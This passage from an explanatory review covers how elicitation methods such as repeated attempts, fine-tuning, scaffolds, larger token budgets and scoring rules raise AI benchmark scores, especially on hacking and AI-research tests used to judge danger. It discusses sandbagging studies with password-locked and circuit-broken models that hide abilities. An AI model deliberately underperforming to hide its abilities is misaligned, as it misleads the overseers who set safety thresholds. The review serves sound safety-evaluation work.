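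McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers in one run without learning whether any was right. Counting only the first or last answer, instead of the best, lowered the scores on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell the most because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct fix kept it, and the scores did not change. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

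Even an automatic check may accept wrong answers. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct, and a system keeps trying until its check accepts an answer. If the check accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of incorrect ones, the accepted answer is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). When p is 0.1, that is 92% if f is 0.01 but only 53% if f is 0.1. When p is 0.01, it is about 50% even with the stricter check, so harder tasks need more reliable checks. Meta's memory tests wrongly counted a halt in a text-decoding function as a successful exploit.

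Some developers already give their models repeated attempts in hacking tests. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An outside team has less to gain from repeated attempts when the developer's score already includes them.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt can. Wei and colleagues included it among five ways an attacker could improve an agent without outside help, along with repeated attempts, more rounds, automatic rewriting of the prompt after failures, and automatic redesign of the agent's workflow. Their agent, which used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, attempted 54 practice puzzles. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions that worked, then tested on 36 other puzzles from the same collection. With eight hours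 on one high-end Nvidia chip, an attacker could raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate.

Such a result does not show whether the training revealed a skill or taught one. *The Elicitation Game* used models whose abilities the researchers had hidden themselves, so they could tell the difference. Some were ordinary password-protected models. Others were made with a more robust method based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when certain behaviour begins. Only fine-tuning restored the circuit-broken models' ability to write code. The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the preferred method for capability tests where testers can use it.

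The earlier paper *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) also found fine-tuning effective. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden ability, even when they covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often worked too, though less reliably. Its advantage is that the tester only has to judge answers, not write them.

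These successes may overstate how well the method works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model conceals because of its own goals or reasoning. Natural gaps may also differ from hidden abilities, since a developer who never trained a model to use a debugger has not hidden anything.

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities. Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model on the same 200 questions, one with worked examples and the other by trial and error with a reward. They gave the original and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. The original model solved 77 at least once, the copy trained on examples solved 73, and the copy trained by reward solved 81. The differences are small, but a tester who had used only worked examples would have underestimated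 what the original model could do.

### Converting gains into training compute

Five points on a maths test and five on a coding test may represent very different improvements. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for post-training enhancements, which are improvements added after a model's main training, and sorted them into five categories. The table gives one example of each and what it requires, as a share of the original training compute or a multiple of the original running cost.

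| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible programs | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
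| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | unchanged |

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
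2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results alone and could usually find only a minimum for the gain from a technique. For example, two PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 540/62, or nine, times as much training compute. The smaller model with step-by-step reasoning scored higher than the larger one without it, so the reasoning raised the score at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have.

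In other cases, the equivalent increase in compute had to be estimated from a trend. One method of training a checking model raised scores by 8 points, and a separate comparison suggested that 200 times as much compute would add 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute (200 to the power of 8/20).

This conversion can greatly exaggerate gains. If extra training hardly improves scores on a benchmark, any enhancement appears to be worth a huge amount of compute. The trend method gave a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting on a maths test, and Davidson and colleagues found some of the method's estimates implausible. The PaLM comparison has a related flaw, because the larger model was trained on too little text for its size and was therefore a weak baseline. The gains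 from step-by-step reasoning were smaller when Davidson and colleagues used newer models.

C′ cannot be estimated for some tasks, such as running an experiment in a chemistry laboratory, because a bare language model cannot do them however much training it has had. A gain on one benchmark also does not carry over to others. OpenAI's InstructGPT training improved instruction following, the skill it targeted, by as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but it brought no gain on many language tests. Gains from several enhancements probably do not multiply when the enhancements are combined.

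Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They had more confidence in the overall pattern that cheap enhancements could match a tenfold or hundredfold increase in training compute in particular areas. Most of their examples came from research papers, whose writers tend to choose benchmarks that favor their method.

### METR's 2024 experiment

METR ran its own experiment on GPT-4, comparing the developer's fine-tuning with outsiders' scaffold work on the same tasks. Of the 195 tasks, which came from 12 groups, 151 involved question answering, estimation and similar reasoning problems. Another 41 involved coding or computer systems, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small website. Only two were hacking tasks, and one was a machine-learning experiment. METR ran the tasks from the smaller groups three times, which gave them more weight, but question answering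 and reasoning still counted for 61% of the score.

METR built six agents. The first three used its basic scaffold with successive versions of GPT-4, which raised the score from 5% to 30%. The other three kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. METR switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for planning, editing files, browsing and viewing images, and finally added the second model that picks between candidate actions. Together these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

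OpenAI's fine-tuning helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

METR gave reasons its estimates could be too high. It picked tasks of a suitable difficulty for these agents, and included some task groups only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% starting score was probably too low.

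Other limits suggest that outsiders could gain more than METR found. METR had limited access to fine-tuning and left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. Most importantly for safety testing, few of the tasks resembled dangerous work. OpenAI had probably put more effort into ordinary assistant skills than into hacking, so outsiders may have more left to gain in hacking, but METR could not measure this with only two hacking tasks.

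### Larger inference budgets

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. Models from late 2025 onwards keep improving well beyond that, at least in hacking. Earlier models had gained little from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. To keep long runs going, AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to save space. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

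Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens. The average run at the 50 million limit still cost only about $10. AISI cautioned that it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

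A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. The two rose almost in proportion, though with wide variation. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

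Token budgets therefore affect estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised UK AISI's estimate of the strongest models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of it. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still rising at the 100 million limit in AISI's test on simulated networks.

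In areas other than hacking, the gains vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested models on five other benchmarks with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the score at a typical published budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
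| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two largest gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The coding gains are small because testers already allow large token budgets for coding. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak.

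Scores also depend on how an agent divides a large token budget. On the mathematics problems, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the maximum budget.

Kassianik and colleagues found a similar contrast within computer security. They rescored completed runs as if the agent had run out of money earlier, so chance variation between runs could not explain the difference. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. On a defensive task, in which the agent searches a company's security logs to reconstruct an attack, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made several hundred more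 tool calls. The researchers think success at this work depends less on the amount of reasoning than on choosing the right searches.

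## Which other cyber and AI-research scores have outsiders raised?

Besides Meta's vulnerability tests, outside teams have reported much higher scores on several hacking and AI-research tests that developers use to judge danger. Most of these scores come from a different model or a different way of counting attempts.

### InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 beginner hacking puzzles from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. An agent solves each puzzle by typing commands in an isolated virtual computer to find hidden text, which it then submits. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100.

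Google DeepMind used the puzzles in March 2024 to check its models for dangerous abilities. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, or about 30%. According to the thesis *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the largest Gemini 1.0 model only slightly outscored Lemur-70B, an open model from the software company Salesforce.

That September, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 puzzles using specialised interactive tools. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that an agent with a simpler scaffold solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%. They did the work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities.

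Palisade ran only OpenAI's models, so the rise from 30% to 95% does not show how much DeepMind underestimated Gemini. Palisade's best agent used model versions from August and September 2024. The sets of puzzles also differed. Palisade dropped 15, most of them because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. DeepMind dropped more, leaving 81 according to Google's documents, but Palisade's list of DeepMind's exclusions would leave 78.

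Removing impossible puzzles raises the percentage solved even if a model solves no more puzzles than before. GPT-4 again solved 40 puzzles when Palisade reran it with the original basic agent and one attempt, but its score rose to 47% because only 85 puzzles remained.

Palisade's results for GPT-4o, on the same 85 puzzles, give a much fairer comparison:

| Scaffold | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
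|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, up to 10 actions | 1 | 26 |
| Basic agent, up to 10 actions | 10 | 43 |
| Improved agent, up to 30 actions | 5 | 79 |
| Improved agent, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o alone, the improved agent solved 36 more puzzles than the basic one, a gain of 42 percentage points, even though it had half as many attempts. This was about four months after OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o. The improved agent could take up to 150 actions per puzzle, compared with 100 for the basic one, but the version with o1-preview solved only four fewer puzzles when its limit was cut from 30 actions per attempt to 10.

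The improved agent wrote out a thought before each action and made a plan partway through. It could also see its full history, while the basic agent saw only its last five actions. Turtayev and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the best version, and no single removal came close to undoing the gain. Among the scaffold changes, switching off the feature that makes GPT-4o reply in a fixed format caused the largest drop, eight puzzles. The fixed format had helped the model write valid commands and submit answers correctly.

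The team improved the agent by reading its logs from these same puzzles and did not report a held-out set. There were also signs that the models had seen some answers in training, as an agent that got stuck sometimes submitted the answer to another puzzle. To check, the team asked an agent to guess answers without doing the work, and it got nine right. The team thought seven of those might simply be easy but could not be sure. Removing all nine from the GPT-4o agent's total still leaves 70, well above 43.

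In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe this as a rise from 40% to 92% in five weeks of work. They attribute the 40% to GPT-4o, but it was GPT-4's score from 2023. GPT-4o's baseline was 31% with one attempt and 51% with ten.

A near-perfect score on easy hacking puzzles is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) classes InterCode-CTF as the easy part of the company's hacking tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 InterCode-CTF puzzles, 10 of 13 medium challenges and one of 13 hard ones. Google based its conclusion about danger on the hard challenges, so an outside team would have to raise the score on those to dispute it.

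Google also reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had become significantly better at these tests since its own first published results. The improvement probably came from both further training and a better scaffold, but Google did not separate their effects.

Researchers still use InterCode-CTF for weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to small models that can run on a user's own hardware. In that setup, the agent is told whether its answer is right and can try again, so its scores are not comparable with those from a single submission.

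### Open competitions

Palisade suspected that any one team's assumptions limit what it can get out of a model. In March 2025 it invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions run with the training company Hack The Box.

The first, AI vs. Humans, had 403 registered teams, 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade chose the difficulty so that the agent design from its InterCode-CTF study would solve about half of the challenges, but that agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents, including one that Palisade had made by giving Anthropic's Claude Code a prompt for hacking contests, solved 19. The best AI team came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

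The scaffold for the top agent, CAI, took about 500 hours to build, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. The competition had only 20 challenges and both agents solved 19, so it could not show whether the longer effort had produced a stronger agent.

The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder, with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two, because their scaffolds could not work with external machines and about two thirds of the challenges required it. The Claude Code agent that had solved 19 of 20 a week earlier was the one that solved five. If Palisade had tested alone, it would have recorded 5 of 62 as the best result. (CAI's rank of 859th is just outside the top 10% that Petrov and Volkov claim.)

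This is good evidence that an experienced team can miss a lot, but weaker evidence that prizes will reliably fix the problem. Only two AI teams entered the second competition, including Palisade, which had invited nine security startups to the first. None accepted, although CAI's makers volunteered. The competitions also allowed different models, so better scaffolds may not explain all the differences. No developer had published a score on the same challenges, so nobody can say how far the entrants exceeded one.

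### An outside scaffold in Anthropic's own tests

Developers can also adopt an outside scaffold before release, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Anthropic used Incalmo, which it credits to outside collaborators and which came from research at Carnegie Mellon University. Incalmo is a layer between a model and a computer network. The model chooses the next step, and Incalmo handles the technical details.

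Anthropic tested the model on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, with five attempts per network. With Incalmo, the model met every objective in at least one attempt on two of the three. Without Incalmo, it failed every attempt at four smaller network challenges, even with 30 attempts. Because the tasks differed, the comparison doesn't measure how much Incalmo helped, but it suggests that the details were a large part of the difficulty.

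Anthropic did not treat the result as a sign of immediate harm, because Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios. That was a fair point about the scaffold at the time, but it is less reassuring about the model, which could already direct a long attack when other software handled the details.

Low scores can also lead a developer to skip harder tests. Anthropic would run its hardest hacking tests only if the model solved medium tasks in at least three categories, including networks, or if experts judged that it had become much more useful to unskilled attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and four of 13 medium ones, so Anthropic skipped the hardest tests. If poor elicitation had caused some of the failures on medium tasks, it would also have kept Anthropic from running the tests most relevant to serious danger.

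According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside teams have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) classes Incalmo, Naptime and EnIGMA as complex scaffolds and InterCode-CTF's original software as a lightweight one. But a scaffold's complexity is a poor guide to its strength, since Palisade's fairly plain agent beat EnIGMA, although with different models and more attempts.

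### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. One task is to speed up a training program without changing the model it produces. Developers use the benchmark to judge whether a model could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified set of four of the tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the solution the model was given, and 1 means matching a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, only slightly above its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6).

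Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reported that Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had previously obtained 0.51 with the same model on the same four tasks. The 0.30 gap was ten times the difference in score between Anthropic's two models.

METR published its score within weeks of Sonnet 3.6's release, so Anthropic had a higher public result to compare with when it reported its own score a few months later. The gap therefore does not show outsiders slowly finding more in a model after its developer has finished testing.

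Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in infrastructure, and that it hoped to reduce those differences in a future release. It did not explain what the differences were or how much they mattered. Its report on its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, listed no RE-Bench section among the autonomy tests.

Google's results suggest that a change in scoring method is one possible explanation. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it to count several attempts and got about 0.72. The updated card gives 0.73. The score rose without any improvement to the scaffold or the model, and Google describes the change as a recalculation "using METR's methodology".

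The effect can be this large because RE-Bench scores vary widely between attempts. For example, a model that scored 0, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.70 in five attempts at a task would average 0.15, but its best score would be 0.70.

Changing the counting rule multiplied Gemini's score by almost five, while METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was only about two and a half times Anthropic's. The counting rule could therefore account for the whole gap if METR's 0.51 gives credit for several attempts and Anthropic's 0.21 is an average of single attempts. This is more likely because, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI-research tasks. Anthropic may also have used a weaker scaffold, but we can't tell from the published figures. To find out, someone would have to score both sets of runs by the same rule.

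Google did not change its conclusion when the score changed. The updated card still describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as "far from matching human performance" and as reaching roughly 10–30% of an expert's performance on average, a few pages after a table that gives 0.73. Google argues in the card that the model could not greatly speed up AI research because its typical (median) attempt performs poorly. In the later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the model's average performance was below the human baseline but that its best attempts at two tasks beat the best expert solutions.

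A company speeding up its own training program can time each result and keep the fastest, so the best attempt is a more useful measure than the average if the company can run several attempts, which may each take hours. In other cases, the average is more useful.

Whether an attempt counts as a success or a failure can also depend on whether the grader uses its best result or its last. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training program more than seven times faster, compared with about four times for an expert's solution. It then kept working, broke its program and ended with one slower than the original.

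Similar choices could decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic set its threshold at a 50% success rate on 42 hard coding tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23%. If one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task, its score could have been anywhere from 23% to 93%, depending on whether it succeeded on the same tasks each time. A developer that scored models this way would probably want a higher threshold and would have to choose it deliberately.

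On another test, which involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, four of 30 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's threshold was 20%, or six of 30, so a small improvement in elicitation could have been enough to reach it.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset, built from METR's published logs, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%, which leaves little room for higher scores on RE-Bench. These rates use a different scale from the 0.21 and 0.51 scores, so they do not help explain the gap between those two.

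### Do companies under-elicit their models?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made the broadest version of this accusation in June 2025. He mainly complained that companies do not explain why their test results show a model is safe. OpenAI, for example, said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system scored 70% on those challenges, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Without a stated threshold, elicitation is harder to argue about, because an outside team cannot overturn a safety claim by raising a score.

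His second complaint was that companies don't bring out their models' full abilities, so the abilities they report are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the real ones. As evidence, he cited the RE-Bench gap, the Meta vulnerability scores that Naptime exceeded, and the practice of allowing only one attempt on AI-research tasks.

He called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that public information is too thin for a systematic analysis. They show that large gaps can happen, but not that most reported scores are far too low. The Meta case is the strongest, since Project Zero reran the same tests on the same model and found a large gain, although the model was not Meta's own. The RE-Bench gap may come mostly from differences in counting, which would make it an instance of his third complaint.

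Stein-Perlman was more cautious in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He wrote that METR's way of reporting RE-Bench results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. He also noted that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, despite large differences between attempts. In the later post, he assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's but said there might be a good reason. He asked Anthropic to explain the difference, which it could do without new experiments.

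His best argument for counting attempts comes from Anthropic, which once planned to give models ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be made much more reliable with little work. The InterCode-CTF results fit that reasoning. GPT-4o solved 43 puzzles in ten attempts with the basic agent and 79 after a few weeks of improvements to the scaffold. But one benchmark of easy puzzles does not show that the same holds for research tasks that take hours, where an occasional success may owe more to luck.

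He also expected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved four of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's newer hacking benchmark, to do much better with a stronger scaffold and more tools. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction. Google had barred internet access for security reasons. It had also concluded that the model had reached an early-warning level for hacking, though not the danger level, and had begun testing more often.

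The replies under the later post are inconclusive. One commenter claimed to know that companies' hacking results were too low because Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the commenter's team was disclosing at the time, but gave no details that others could check. Another defended high danger thresholds because tests leave out much of what real work demands, such as long-term memory. On that view, a model can score well and still be far from dangerous, so under-elicitation matters less. This is a reasonable argument about where to set the threshold, but it does not help a developer whose model would have crossed its stated threshold with better elicitation.

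None of those commenters said they worked for a developer. The closest thing to a company's reply is in the earlier post, where Stein-Perlman says someone reasonable at Anthropic disagreed with him about allowing only one attempt on coding tasks. He admits he can't yet state that person's argument in a form they would accept.

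## How far have outsiders raised scores in coding, mathematics and question answering?

Outside teams have also added 30 points or more to scores on ordinary benchmarks, but the starting score has rarely come from the model's developer. Gains from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, because developers have since built the techniques into their models.

### Step-by-step prompting (2022)

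GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed models eight worked examples before each question, with the reasoning written out. GPT-3 solved 15.6% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 46.9% when they included the reasoning. Google's own PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, then got much of the same improvement without giving the model examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, and prompted it again for the final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%.

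In both papers, the researchers who proposed the technique also measured the low starting scores. OpenAI had already done better with GPT-3 in 2021, reaching about 55% by fine-tuning the model and training a second one to pick the best of 100 answers. The outsiders' prompts recovered most of that gain at almost no cost, but they did not beat OpenAI's score on GPT-3.

Small models gained little or got worse, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. An evaluator who tested only a small model would have dismissed the technique.

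In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI now advises users not to tell such models to think step by step.

### Medprompt (2023)

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on it in a March 2023 paper written mostly by Microsoft researchers. In November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised this to 90.2% without training the model further. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

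- For each question, a search finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt as examples.
- GPT-4 itself writes the reasoning for those examples.
- GPT-4 answers five times with the options in a different order, and the majority wins.

Nori and colleagues set aside part of the data while they developed the prompts. Medprompt did about as well on that part as on the rest, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

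OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no MedQA score, so the nine-point gain is over Microsoft's own earlier result. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, allows a more direct comparison with OpenAI. OpenAI reported 86.4% in March 2023, and Microsoft reached 90.1% that December with an extended version of Medprompt that made many more model calls per question. Microsoft therefore beat the developer's reported score by under four points, which cut errors by about a quarter. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft was also unusually close to the developer for an outsider.

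A year later, the Microsoft team found that o1-preview with no special prompting often beat GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding worked examples made o1-preview perform worse.

### SWE-agent (2024)

The researchers who built the original SWE-bench, mostly at Princeton, published its first scores in October 2023. The benchmark had 2,294 tasks, some of which later became SWE-bench Verified. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write its whole fix in one answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

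Much of the same team then built SWE-agent, which lets a model work through a repository using commands designed for models. One command shows a file a hundred lines at a time, and the editor rejects changes that contain syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks with the earlier method and 12.47% with SWE-agent.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary command line and tested it on a 300-task subset. It solved 2.67% of the tasks with the single-answer method, 11% with the command line and 18% with SWE-agent. So more than half of the gain came from letting the model run commands and see the results.

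OpenAI had published neither of the low scores, so SWE-agent's gain is over a baseline that the benchmark's authors had set themselves. The special commands soon mattered less. In 2025 members of the group released a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers a model nothing but a command line, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified. (That set is smaller and easier, and has flaws of its own.)

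### The olympiad pipeline (2025)

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year, worth seven points each, and contestants must prove their answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested released models on the 2025 problems as soon as the problems were public. Two human judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. The best models scored just under 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.6%, even though the test generated 32 answers to each problem and kept the best. Gizmodo reported that no public model scored more than 13 points in the early tests, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

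Within days, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, claimed that the same model could solve five of the six. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Gemini drafts several proofs, under a prompt that puts rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and extends each draft.
3. Acting as an examiner, it lists every fault and classes each as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
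4. It checks that list for false complaints.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes the examiner five times. Part of the gain probably comes from a larger inference budget. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per answer, and the first drafts almost always used them all, so the second step gave the model more tokens to finish.

The researchers disclosed that the first version of the result used hints on two of the five problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still got proofs of both, at a higher cost. The same pipeline also solved five problems with either GPT-5 or xAI's Grok 4 as the model.

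The grading is a bigger problem, because MathArena's judges graded the plain model, while Huang and Yang offered their published proofs as evidence for their own score. They reported about 85.7%, or 36 points out of 42, although five complete proofs earn only 35.

Models can score proofs too highly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, compares model and human marking on the 2026 USA olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 85.7%, but the final human-checked score was 74.4%. GPT-5.4 marked far more accurately, matching the 74.4% exactly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron that officially entered the 2026 IMO. The system's own checker and a separate jury of models both credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point.

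MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's public code on the IMC 2025, a contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% with the pipeline, which removed 87% of the failures and would have moved the model from 92nd to third among 434 human contestants. This is the best evidence for the method, because someone else ran it on problems its makers could not have tuned it to.

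Neither of the low scores came from Google. Its own entry, Gemini Deep Think, officially scored 35 out of 42 at the same IMO, and OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model whose proofs former medallists marked, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Neither system was public at the time. The pipeline therefore brought a released model close to what its developer could already do with an unreleased one.

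A year later the strongest models needed little such help. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 2026 IMO for *AutoFyn Technical Report*, first in a coding agent from each model's provider and then in AutoFyn, a scaffold they had built. AutoFyn works in many rounds, restarts the model each time with a short written record, and searches for counterexamples to the steps of a proof.

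| Model | Provider's agent (out of 42) | AutoFyn (out of 42) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

These are the scaffold makers' own figures, though a panel of three past medallists reviewed the grading. The two setups also differed in running time and tools, and Hasan and colleagues did not work out which difference mattered. The three weaker models never solved Problem 3 in either setup, so the model still limited what the scaffold could achieve.

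Harder tests still leave room for large gains. Lean-Eval has 304 problems, and a model must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that its scaffold raised GPT-5.6's score from an official 112 problems to 251. Lenient grading cannot explain that gain, but a much larger inference budget might.

### CORE-Bench (2025)

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data, must get the code running with only the README for instructions, and then answers questions about the results. The researchers who built the benchmark, mainly at Princeton, also run a public leaderboard for which they test many models with the same scaffolds. Their scaffold for CORE-Bench is called CORE-Agent.

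In late November 2025 the CORE-Bench team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the benchmark with the team's own agent. Within about a week Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They checked his result for three days and confirmed a score of 78%, which Sayash Kapoor announced on December 3 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

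Carlini had also found grading mistakes. The authors had run each task three times and accepted answers within the range of their own results. Where those results were identical, even a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other questions were ambiguous. The authors marked eight tasks as correct after checking the answers by hand, and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left.

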